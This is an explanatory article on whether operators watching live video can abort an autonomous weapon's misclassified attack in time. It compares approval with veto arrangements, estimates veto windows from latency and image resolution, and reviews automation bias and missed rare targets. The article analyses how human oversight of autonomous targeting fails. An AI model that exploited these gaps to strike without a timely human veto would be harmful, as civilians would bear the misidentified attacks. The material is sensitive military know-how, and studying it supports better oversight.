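# Human override of autonomous weapon misclassifications from live video: can operators intervene in time?

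## What it means to override a weapon from a live feed

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons carry a camera and a radio link, so a person far from the target can watch live video as the weapon flies. An override is any human action that stops or changes an attack the weapon has selected. Makers and users of such weapons often say that if the software picks the wrong target, the operator will see the mistake and call off the attack.

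In this invented example, a loitering munition flies above a road behind a front line. It is an expendable armed drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. Its classifier is software that assigns what a sensor detects to a category such as tank, truck or person. Before launch, the crew loaded target profiles, which describe the kinds of object to attack. A civilian truck drives into view carrying steel pipes under a loose tarpaulin, and the classifier matches it to the profile for a rocket launcher. The munition turns towards the truck. Some kilometres away, the operator watches the truck on a screen, where the software has drawn a box around it and labelled it "rocket launcher". The operator recognises the pipes and sends the abort, the command that makes a weapon break off its attack (also called a wave-off for loitering munitions). The munition pulls up and resumes circling.

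The label was a misclassification, a wrong category that leads the weapon to attack something it should not. Everything the operator knew about the truck came through the screen, and the operator sent the abort through the same console. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as the normal position of anyone who runs a weapon from a distance. The interface is both the operator's sensory connection to the machine and the means of switching it off.

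### Approval and veto

One fact is missing from the example: what the munition would have done if the operator had looked away.

Under approval, the weapon does not attack until a person says yes, while under veto it attacks unless a person says no in time. If the operator's screen freezes, or the operator is still unsure what the truck is carrying, the munition destroys the truck under veto but not under approval. An approval weapon hits the truck only if a person makes a mistake, while a veto weapon also hits it if the person responds too late.

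If the link drops, a weapon that needs an operator's approval to strike holds fire even when the target is real, so a genuine rocket launcher can drive away. An army that faces heavy jamming therefore has a reason to want weapons that can finish an attack on their own. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile with software that can lock onto fixed targets in an emergency without the operator. The article treats such features as a fallback for when direct control fails.

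Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a study of tutors who supervised a teaching chatbot, use a distinction from the researchers Baum and Laux that fits weapons well. A person who must approve is part of the process, which produces nothing without them, while a person with a veto stands outside a process that runs by default and can only correct it. Faas and colleagues add that someone who approves as a matter of routine supplies no oversight.

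Many weapons combine the two arrangements. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers advertise most of them as requiring an operator's approval to attack, with an option to abort if conditions change afterwards. The operator of the Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, chooses the area where the weapon circles, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on video before authorising the attack, and can in principle still abort afterwards. Once the operator has authorised the dive, they effectively have only a veto, because the Harop will hit unless someone acts. Bode and Watts could not verify from open sources when crews use the manual and autonomous modes of such weapons.

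A Swedish test in January 2026 came close to a pure veto arrangement. Amir (2026) reported the strike in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, and the details here come from a Ukrainian summary of that report, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). People set the limits of the mission and started it. A small drone over a snowy range then detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot with a continuous link stood by but never intervened, so the test gave no evidence on whether the pilot could have stopped the drone.

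A weapon that operators can override may still count as autonomous. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote the US definition in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which expressly includes such weapons. They also argue for describing autonomy function by function, since a weapon may find and track objects on its own but leave the decision to attack to a person.

Approval is usually called "human in the loop" and veto "human on the loop", but writers use these terms inconsistently. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of an on-the-loop weapon as one whose operator "can override the robots' actions". The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a self-aiming rifle as on-the-loop, though it will not fire until a human has selected the target, which is much closer to approval. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*,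 counts four arrangements that people describe with that phrase. "Approval" and "veto" are harder to confuse because they make clear what happens when the operator does nothing.

### Levels of automation

Engineers distinguished approving a machine's action from vetoing it long before the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled submersibles and their mechanical arms, set out ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later restated the scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts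 and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

Approval is therefore level 5 and veto is level 6. An operator who does not respond prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

The scale comes from undersea work. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that civilian engineers often let a machine work alone under supervision because signals take too long for direct control, as in the deep sea or outer space. A submersible can often wait on the seabed while its operator thinks, but a munition in a dive keeps getting closer to the target.

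Sharkey (2018) shortened the scale to five levels for weapons and judged each one in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. Sharkey is a roboticist and chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

| Sharkey's level | Division of work | If the operator does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | Ideal |
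| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses | No attack | Could be acceptable, if the person really deliberates |
| 3 (approval) | The program selects a target and a person must approve | No attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 (veto) | The program selects a target and a person has restricted time to veto | Attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Attack | Unacceptable |

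Sharkey rejects approval because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. He rejects veto because its short deadline makes that bias worse, and because an attack that goes ahead unless the operator stops it undermines the presumptions that protect civilians in the laws of war.

Automation bias is a serious concern under both approval and veto, since it can lead an operator to approve a wrong target or fail to veto one. But a dead radio link or a distracted operator endangers a misclassified truck only under veto, where the weapon strikes unless someone stops it. Giving approval and veto the same verdict hides this large practical difference. A single number also describes a weapon like the Harop badly, because the Harop moves from approval to something like veto within one flight.

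### Which mistakes a camera can reveal

In the example, the classifier got the type of object wrong, which is the mistake a live picture is best suited to catch. The ICRC report explains that a second look by a person is worth having because image-recognition software doesn't understand meaning or context, so it makes mistakes that a human never would. Where people and software fail in different ways, one can catch the other's errors.

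The operator needs a good enough picture to spot the error, and dust, darkness or a bad angle can make pipes and rocket tubes look alike to anyone. Even in a clear picture, the type of vehicle does not settle whether it is a lawful target, because a civilian truck might be carrying artillery shells to the front under a closed tarpaulin, where neither the operator nor the classifier could see them.

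People also fill gaps in what they see. Sharkey imagines an observer who mistakes muckrakes for rifles as farm workers load them onto a truck. A label on the screen makes such mistakes more likely. Faas and colleagues stress that useful oversight needs a judgement at least partly independent of the system being overseen, and an operator who first sees the truck in a box marked "rocket launcher" has already lost some of that independence.

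The classifier can also get an object's type right but its side wrong, for example by labeling a tank from the operator's own army as an enemy tank. The video may help very little in this case. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so the operator often cannot tell whose tank it is from the outline alone. Painted markings help if they face the camera and are not covered in mud. Otherwise, another ten seconds of video will not help, and the operator needs information from elsewhere, such as a current map of friendly positions or a radio call to the nearby unit.

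In the third kind of error, the classification is correct but the scene changes. The classifier identifies a rocket launcher, the operator agrees, and then a bus stops next to it. The likely harm to civilians has increased, so an attack that was lawful a moment ago may no longer be. Bode and Watts give this as the standard case for an abort, in which a non-combatant enters the area after the weapon has detected its target. The classifier may give no warning because its label is still correct, so the operator has to notice the bus unprompted.

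A live camera can show such a change if the bus is in the frame. For a camera with a fixed lens, the width of ground in view is roughly 2*d*·tan(*θ*/2), where *d* is the distance to the target and *θ* is the angle of the lens. A 30-degree lens covers about 536 metres from a kilometre away and about 54 metres from a hundred metres away. As the munition dives, the operator sees the target in more detail but less of the area around it. People inside a building next to the launcher may never appear on camera.

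Some weapons give the operator no picture to check. The Harpy, an older relative of the Harop, homes in on radar signals. According to Bode and Watts, it flies to an area its operator has chosen, searches for emissions in frequency bands the crew set beforehand, and can dive onto a matching radar without direct supervision. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can break off on its own and return to circling, so the enemy radar crew may be able to stop the attack more reliably than the crew that launched it.

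The ICRC report uses anti-radar weapons like the Harpy to distinguish two senses of predictability. Such a weapon may respond to the right signal every time, but its user still does not know which radar it will strike, when, or whether civilians will be nearby. Skill at reading video does not reduce that uncertainty. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists weapons of the Harpy's class alongside the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems as weapons that can engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

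### The ICRC's three conditions

The ICRC report names three things that an operator needs in order to supervise an autonomous weapon effectively:

- continuous situational awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what the weapon is doing and what is around it
- enough time to intervene
- a working means of intervening, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls

For the truck, awareness required a picture sharp enough to show the pipes and an operator who looked at them properly. The time available was the veto window, which runs from when an error becomes visible to the last moment an abort still works. The means was a radio link that stayed up during the dive. Awareness can be measured by how many errors operators catch, the veto window in seconds, and the link by how many commands arrive.

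The link, the video and the time left to veto also affect one another. Jamming can cut off both the video and the abort command. Even when the link works, delayed video gives the operator an outdated view and less time to act on it. An operator who wants to be more certain about the truck has to use some of the veto window to keep looking.

The ICRC treats supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon as an absolute minimum, and warns that even an operator who has all three conditions may fail. Besides automation bias, it describes a "moral buffer", in which operators come to treat the machine as a legitimate authority and shift responsibility for the attack onto it. The report's clearest evidence from real weapons concerns time, as air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

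## How many seconds the operator has

An operator can stop a weapon only if the abort command arrives while the weapon still has room to turn away. Knowing the weapon's speed, camera and radio link is enough to estimate how long the operator has to spot an error and act on it.

### The time budget

The veto window opens when the picture first allows the operator to identify the object. If the weapon is then at distance *R* from the target and closing at speed *v*, it will hit in *R*/*v* seconds. It also needs some time to swing clear, and an abort that arrives during that last stretch comes too late. So:

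time available = *R*/*v* − turning time

time needed = video latency + noticing + recognising + deciding + any call for authority + command latency

An override works only if the time needed is no greater than the time available.

For the truck carrying steel pipes, video latency is the time its image takes to reach the operator's screen. Noticing ends when something about the load draws the operator's attention. Recognising ends when the operator knows that the load is pipes, and deciding ends when the operator presses the abort control. If the rules require the operator to ask a superior first, that call adds to the total time. Command latency is the time the abort command takes to reach the munition.

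Noticing, recognising and deciding overlap and are hard to time separately. It is easier to calculate the total time left for all three by subtracting both latencies from the time available. We call this total the judgement time.

### Delays on the link

Engineers measure video delay "glass to glass", from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) explains that network delay alone understates the total, because the camera's frame rate and the compression and decompression of the video also add delay. Its test rig used a microcontroller connected to an LED and a light sensor to time a frame's trip from camera to monitor.

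Video delays are small over short distances. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017), which describes a drone steered by body movements, measured 48 milliseconds for a first-person-view camera and goggles. *ReDrone5G* (Mehmood, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found average video delays for a camera drone of 78 milliseconds over a commercial 5G network in Turkey and 43 milliseconds over a private one in Norway. *AirSwarm* (2025) reports a much longer delay, 175 milliseconds, for a cheap consumer drone hovering ten metres from its controller. Compression and the limited capacity of the Wi-Fi link caused most of that delay, since commands crossed the same link in 26 milliseconds.

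Satellite links are slower. A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator, so a signal travels about 71,600 kilometres up and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The video and the abort command each make that trip once, which takes almost half a second in total, excluding processing time. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a typical range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way for aircraft beyond the horizon. Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) used higher estimates for the one-way delay in their study of how delayed radio calls from drone pilots affect air traffic controllers.

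| Link | Video delay | Command delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person-view camera and goggles | 0.05 s | 0.06 s there and back, on the fastest radio tested | *Embodied Flight with a Drone* |
| Private 5G | 0.04 s | 0.07 s there and back | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Public 5G, up to 100 m | 0.08 s | 0.10 s there and back | Mehmood and colleagues |
| Consumer Wi-Fi drone, 10 m | 0.17 s | 0.03 s | *AirSwarm* |
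| Satellite | 0.25 to 1.0 s | 0.25 to 1.0 s | Thirtyacre |
| Ground network (estimate for voice) | 0.4 s one way | 0.4 s one way | Hayashi and colleagues |
| Satellite (estimate for voice) | 0.9 s one way | 0.9 s one way | Hayashi and colleagues |
| Long satellite route (estimate for voice) | 2.0 s one way | 2.0 s one way | Hayashi and colleagues |

The short-range figures are averages measured on civilian drones in favourable conditions, without jamming. On the public 5G network, Mehmood and colleagues found that about 5% of the one-second periods they analysed had a command round trip above 150 milliseconds, 1.5 times the mean. A time budget for an abort should use the slow end of the distribution, because the operator sends the command only once or twice and can't control how slow the link is at that moment.

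Newer equipment can shorten the delay. According to the National Guard, a satellite upgrade to the MQ-9, a large armed drone, reduces transmission time by a factor of ten. The Guard gives no starting figure, so we can't tell how many seconds the crew gains. NAVAIR's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing*, an article from the US Navy's aviation command, quotes a tester who knew of no published standard for acceptable delay between a drone operator's input and the feedback. For comparison, the pilot of a crewed F/A-18 sees the result of moving the controls in less than a tenth of a second.

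Latency harms continuous steering more than it harms a single command. Thirtyacre put 29 fighter pilots through 348 simulated dogfights with total delays of up to 1.25 seconds, and scored their position from −1 (directly in front of the opponent) to 1 (directly behind). The longest delay lowered scores by 0.406 points in the high-speed fights. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also struggled to control their speed. An operator trying to steer a munition by hand onto safe ground would have the same problems. If the operator only had to press an abort button and the munition flew the escape manoeuvre on its own, the delay would only make the manoeuvre start later.

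### How long people take

Researchers have often measured a comparable task in automated driving. Puscas also draws lessons from vehicle automation for weapon interfaces. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself but can signal the driver to take over at short notice. Takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

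*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. One of them, a meta-analysis of 520 cases, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the mean in individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average was much lower, at 1.14 seconds, so the setting matters.

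Busy scenes slow people down. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The standard deviation in heavy traffic was 1.17 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than the mean took about 4.7 seconds. The distributions also have a long tail on the slow side, so Liang and colleagues warn against planning around the mean and propose giving each driver a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) lists 18 factors that affect takeover time, including the driver's age, the urgency of the situation, the kind of alert and whatever else the driver was doing. Its 519 data points are means for groups of drivers, so most of the variation between individuals is lost.

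The comparison with weapons is loose, and in two respects it makes the operator's task look easier than it is. First, a takeover starts with an alarm, but a misclassification triggers none because the software treats its own label as correct. Second, a driver can often sensibly start braking before understanding the situation, but the munition's operator has to work out whether the truck is a rocket launcher, since aborting every attack would make the weapon useless.

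In another respect, the comparison is too harsh. Many of the drivers were on the phone, reading or watching a video when the request to take over came, while an operator may already be looking at the target with a hand on the abort control. Drivers also tend to respond faster when they have less time, though they then perform worse. Based on the driver data, two to four seconds seems a reasonable guess for an attentive operator with a clear picture and one weapon to watch. An operator who is busy with another munition when the window opens will need longer.

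Operators may never notice an error, even when they have minutes to catch it. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a child was visible on surveillance video minutes before a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul.

Requesting authority can easily take longer than all the other steps. *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports that extra analysts reduce errors in drone strikes but may slow the decision to fire, and that one Marine battalion had revised its procedures to speed up strikes. When a diving weapon will strike unless vetoed, an operator who must ask permission to abort is much worse placed than one who may abort first and explain afterwards.

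### When the picture is good enough

The remaining term is *R*, the distance at which the operator can tell what the object is. The usual way to estimate it goes back to John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army. In 1958 Johnson had observers look at military targets through viewing devices and increased the distance until they could barely do a given task. He also found the finest pattern of dark and light bars, placed in the same view, that they could still make out at that distance. The detail required for the task was then measured by how many cycles of that pattern, each made up of one dark bar and one light bar, would fit across the target.

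| Task | What the observer can tell | Cycles across the target | Pixels, at two per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 | 2 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as truck or tank | 4.0 | 8 |
| Identification | Which member of the class, such as one model of tank | 6.4 | 12.8 |

*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) traces how later researchers tested and revised these figures. The last column assumes that a digital camera needs at least two pixels to show a cycle, one for the dark bar and one for the light. "Across the target" usually means across its smallest visible dimension. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) explains that this was normally the height of a combat vehicle or the width of a person.

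Recognition is too coarse for the truck. A rocket launcher built on a truck chassis is also a truck, so the operator has to distinguish between kinds of truck, and identification is the closer match. The criteria fit people less well. They have no level for telling a fighter from a farmer, which may depend on seeing a rifle far narrower than the person holding it. Sjaardema and colleagues mention work on such problems, including how to tell someone pointing a rifle from someone using an axe.

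Johnson's numbers also describe a 50% success rate. At 6.4 cycles, half of the observers get the answer right. Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, gives the formula that analysts used to convert between success rates:

*P* = *x*^*E* / (1 + *x*^*E*), with *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*x*

Here *x* is the number of cycles on the target divided by the number needed for 50% success. The success rate reaches 90% when *x* is 1.75, which corresponds to 11.2 cycles, or about 22 pixels, on the target.

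The angle of view can matter even more. In one study that Leachtenauer reviews, observers looking at tanks from a slant needed 13 television lines for 50% success, which is almost exactly Johnson's figure. When other researchers showed vehicles from directly above, observers needed about 30 lines for tanks and at least 45 for trucks and other equipment, although those figures are for success rates above 90%. An observer can go by a vehicle's outline from the side, but many vehicles are rectangles from above, so the observer has to rely on smaller details inside the outline. An operator watching through the nose of a munition in a steep dive sees the target largely from above, which makes the task harder.

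### A munition in a dive

The following example uses assumed values and does not describe any particular weapon:

- The munition dives straight at the target at 45 metres per second.
- Its camera is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 20 degrees.
- The operator needs 12.8 pixels across the object to identify it.
- The vehicle is 2.3 metres wide and the person 0.75 metres wide.
- To miss, the munition must move 20 metres sideways, and it can turn at 1.5 g, or 14.7 metres per second squared.
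- Video and command latency add up to 0.6 seconds.

Each pixel covers 20/1,280 of a degree, or 27 centimetres at one kilometre. At that distance, the 12.8 pixels needed for identification span about 3.5 metres, so the vehicle is still too small to identify. The vehicle fills 12.8 pixels at about 660 metres, 14.6 seconds before impact. The person does so only at about 215 metres, 4.8 seconds before impact.

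The turning time follows from the formula for constant acceleration, distance = ½*at*². A munition accelerating sideways at 14.7 metres per second squared takes √(40/14.7), or about 1.65, seconds to move 20 metres aside. This excludes the time its control surfaces take to respond, and 20 metres may not be enough to protect people from a large warhead.

Subtracting 1.65 seconds for the turn and 0.6 seconds for latency leaves the operator 12.4 seconds to judge the vehicle and 2.5 seconds to judge the person. If total latency rises to 2 seconds, the slow end of Thirtyacre's satellite range, those times fall to 11 seconds and 1.1 seconds.

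The extra delay makes little difference for the vehicle. Eleven or twelve seconds is several times the average takeover time in cars, so an attentive operator has a good chance of aborting in time. For the person, 2.5 seconds is already slightly less than the 2.72-second average, so an operator who reacts like the average driver sends the abort too late. With only 1.1 seconds, even an operator who matched the 1.14-second average from real cars would be slightly too late, and those drivers had an alarm to alert them.

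These results could easily be off by a second or more. Ratches and colleagues found that their laboratory's model of infrared sights predicted range in the field to within about 20%. An error of that size would change the operator's time to judge the vehicle by 2.9 seconds either way and the time to judge the person by about one second, leaving between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds for the person.

Requiring 90% success instead of 50% has a larger effect. The vehicle then becomes identifiable at about 375 metres and the person at about 125, which leaves the operator 6.1 seconds to judge the vehicle and half a second to judge the person. In practice, half a second is too short for an operator who sees only this picture to save the person.

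The operator can recognise the truck with the pipes from a long way off, but can see the classification error only once the ends of the pipes are visible. Leachtenauer reports an experiment with aerial photographs in which observers needed one to two cycles, or two to four pixels, across a small detail to use it as a clue. A pipe 15 centimetres across fills two pixels at 275 metres and four at about 140. The operator would then have between 0.8 and 3.9 seconds of judgement time, much less than the 12.4 seconds estimated from the truck's size.

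The operator may also need to find someone whom the software hasn't marked, such as a pedestrian near the edge of the frame. Johnson's observers had practically unlimited time. Sjaardema and colleagues describe later models in which the chance of finding an object within *t* seconds is *P*∞(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)), where *P*∞ is the chance with unlimited time and *τ* is the average time it takes to find the object. Suppose that *τ* is 3 seconds and that any operator would eventually find the pedestrian. The chance of having found them is 57% after 2.5 seconds and 31% after 1.1 seconds. The operator would still have to decide and press the control.

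### Changing the assumptions

The table shows the judgement time when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Vehicle, 0.6 s latency | Vehicle, 2 s latency | Person, 0.6 s latency | Person, 2 s latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.4 s | 11.0 s | 2.5 s | 1.1 s |
| 90% success in identification | 6.1 s | 4.7 s | 0.5 s | Too late |
| Speed of 90 m/s | 5.1 s | 3.7 s | 0.1 s | Too late |
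| Compression halves the useful resolution | 5.1 s | 3.7 s | 0.1 s | Too late |
| Lens covers 10 degrees | 27.0 s | 25.6 s | 7.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Fog hides everything beyond 300 m | 4.4 s | 3.0 s | 2.5 s | 1.1 s |

Doubling the speed halves the time to impact, but the turn and the latency take as long as before. The operator's judgement time therefore falls by more than half, from 2.5 seconds to almost nothing. Guided missiles can fly several times faster still.

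Compression has the same effect as speed in this example, because losing half the useful detail halves the distance at which the operator can identify anything. Designers may accept some loss of detail in return for a shorter video delay. *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023), a survey of drone video, reports that the delay at the transmitter rises with resolution and that efforts to reduce the delay affect picture quality.

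Latency subtracts a fixed number of seconds from the operator's time, while resolution scales the whole time to impact. The person becomes identifiable 4.8 seconds before impact, so giving up 10% of the resolution for a faster link loses about half a second and helps only if it cuts latency by more than that. For the vehicle, the same reduction loses about 1.5 seconds. A short-range radio link has a total delay of only a few tenths of a second, less than either loss, so the operator is better off with the sharper picture. The faster picture makes more sense for someone who steers by hand, as Thirtyacre's pilots did.

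Narrowing the lens's angle of view from 20 to 10 degrees doubles the distance at which each object becomes identifiable and gives the operator 7.3 seconds to judge the person. It also shows less of the surroundings, about 17 metres of ground instead of 35 at a hundred metres from the target. An operator who has zoomed in on the truck sees its load earlier but may miss the bus pulling up beside it. A camera that can switch between the two angles would help, provided the operator has time to switch.

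If fog hides everything beyond 300 metres, the operator's time to judge a vehicle falls from 12.4 to 4.4 seconds. The time to judge a person stays at 2.5 seconds at best, because a person is too small to identify beyond 215 metres even without fog. Thin haze should matter less over such short distances. In a simple model that Sjaardema and colleagues reproduce, cutting the light that gets through the air to a tenth lowered the chance of detection from 0.85 to 0.32 at the longest range but made no difference at the shortest.

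Infrared cameras can work at night and through some fog, but they may lose details such as paint. In a 2003 test with twelve tanks, observers needed 7.5 cycles for 50% success with visible light and 11.5 with infrared. In the dive example, that would mean 10.2 seconds of judgement time by day and 5.9 at night. In a later test with small boats, observers needed fewer cycles with infrared than with visible light, so the effect of infrared depends on what the operator is looking at.

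### A second drone with a better view

All these limits apply to the munition's own camera, which gets a good picture only by approaching the target. A second drone with a longer lens can stay at a safe distance and send a good picture before the dive begins.

Suppose a drone circles 800 metres from the target with a camera of the same resolution and a 5-degree lens. The camera puts almost 14 pixels across the person, enough for identification by Johnson's measure. If the munition starts its dive 1,500 metres out, it takes 33 seconds to arrive. With the same turning time and a total latency of 0.6 seconds, the operator has 31 seconds to judge the person, compared with 2.5 seconds from the munition's camera alone. With 2 seconds of latency, the operator still has almost 30 seconds.

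The second drone can also view the truck from the side, where the outline and the ends of the pipes are easier to make out, while the munition views the tarpaulin from above. Viewing angle made a large difference in several experiments Sjaardema and colleagues describe. In one simulation of battlefield smoke, observers were over 30% more likely to detect a tank from the side than from the front.

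The gain depends on the operator knowing that both cameras show the same truck. On a road with several similar trucks, matching the two pictures takes time, and a mistake could lead the operator to clear the wrong one. The second drone also needs its own link, with its own latency, and someone to watch its video. If that person doesn't hold the abort control, they have to pass the warning to the person who does, which adds a delay similar to that of a call for authority.

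A better view can't reveal an error before it exists. If a cyclist rides up to the truck four seconds before impact, the veto window opens only then. After 1.65 seconds for the turn and 0.6 seconds for latency, the operator has 1.75 seconds to notice the cyclist and abort. With 2 seconds of latency, the operator has about a third of a second.

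## Whether the operator notices the mistake

The time budget holds only if the operator is looking at the right part of the picture and is ready to disagree with the label. Even with ten seconds to spare and the ends of the pipes in clear view, an operator may be watching the road ahead of the truck. Another may look straight at the pipes and see rocket tubes because the box on the screen is labeled "rocket launcher". Most research on these failures is on people outside the military who search luggage or mammograms or work with computer advice.

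### Why people miss rare targets

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it for Britain's Royal Air Force, which was concerned with radar watches. He had people watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they were missing more of them. The operator of a loitering munition may also watch for a long time before anything happens.

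In experiments like Mackworth's, the signal lasts only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and airport screeners have an easier task in this respect, since each image stays on the screen until they move on. They still miss rare targets. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues ran an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a proportion of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

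Detection gets worse still for rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The published study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that a logarithmic curve fitted the results well, meaning that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

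Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and others in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards became rare.

An operator with a veto has to spot the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is right 99 times out of 100, its mistakes are as rare as the targets in the harder version of Wolfe's task, and they become rarer as the classifier improves.

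Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives a common explanation: when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention. In that study, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

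Drifting attention can't explain every result. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people searched for two kinds of target at once, one defined by its colour and the other by its orientation. When the experimenters changed the mix but kept the total number of targets constant, people missed more of whichever kind was rarer. By the same logic, an alert operator scanning for enemy vehicles could easily miss a pedestrian.

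Habit can also make operators miss mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "no target" sometimes start giving that answer before they have finished looking. An operator who approves hundreds of attacks in a row could likewise start pressing "approve" too early. Under veto, the operator presses a button only to stop an attack, so this habit can't form, but nothing prompts the operator to look either.

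Fatigue may affect an operator's confidence more than their ability to detect threats. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested people who searched for undersea threats with and without automatic cues to possible targets. The cues did not improve detection even when people were alert. Tired people with the cues detected as many threats as alert ones, but fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms. For a weapon operator, a false alarm means mistaking a harmless object for a target, so a tired operator might feel surer of a mistake that could kill civilians.

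### What a label does to the operator's judgement

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person accepts a wrong output, as when the operator believes the label on the truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the operator overlooks a cyclist whom the software hasn't marked. The best-known experiments test for errors of commission.

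One of the earliest studies of this question with a weapon involved the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. The Navy was designing a version that controllers could redirect in flight, and Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a new target. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then had each make two choices from printed tables of missiles and targets. Only one of the two tables had symbols showing the computer's ranking of the candidate missiles. For half the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because of a piece of intelligence it could not take into account.

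The students chose faster with the recommendations. They gave significantly fewer correct answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (*p* = .024), and they took no longer to decide, so the conflicting intelligence doesn't seem to have slowed them down. An operator who has to weigh a map or a radio call against the system's label for a friendly tank faces a similar choice.

The Tomahawk experiment was a small paper-based test with one aided choice per student, so it is weak evidence of how often a trained controller would make the same mistake. The result still worried Cummings and Guerlain enough that they left the recommendations out of their next prototype.

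Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily people give up a judgement they have already made. They presented the task as a drone strike and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as holding enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

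| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 135, at a university | 423, online |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

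If a person is right 65% of the time and a robot disagrees with them at random, the person will be right in about 65% of those disagreements. People who changed their minds therefore changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its answers in a text box, much like a label on an operator's screen.

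Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to model real targeting. One important difference is that their participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished, while an operator can keep looking at the target on live video. On average, participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100.

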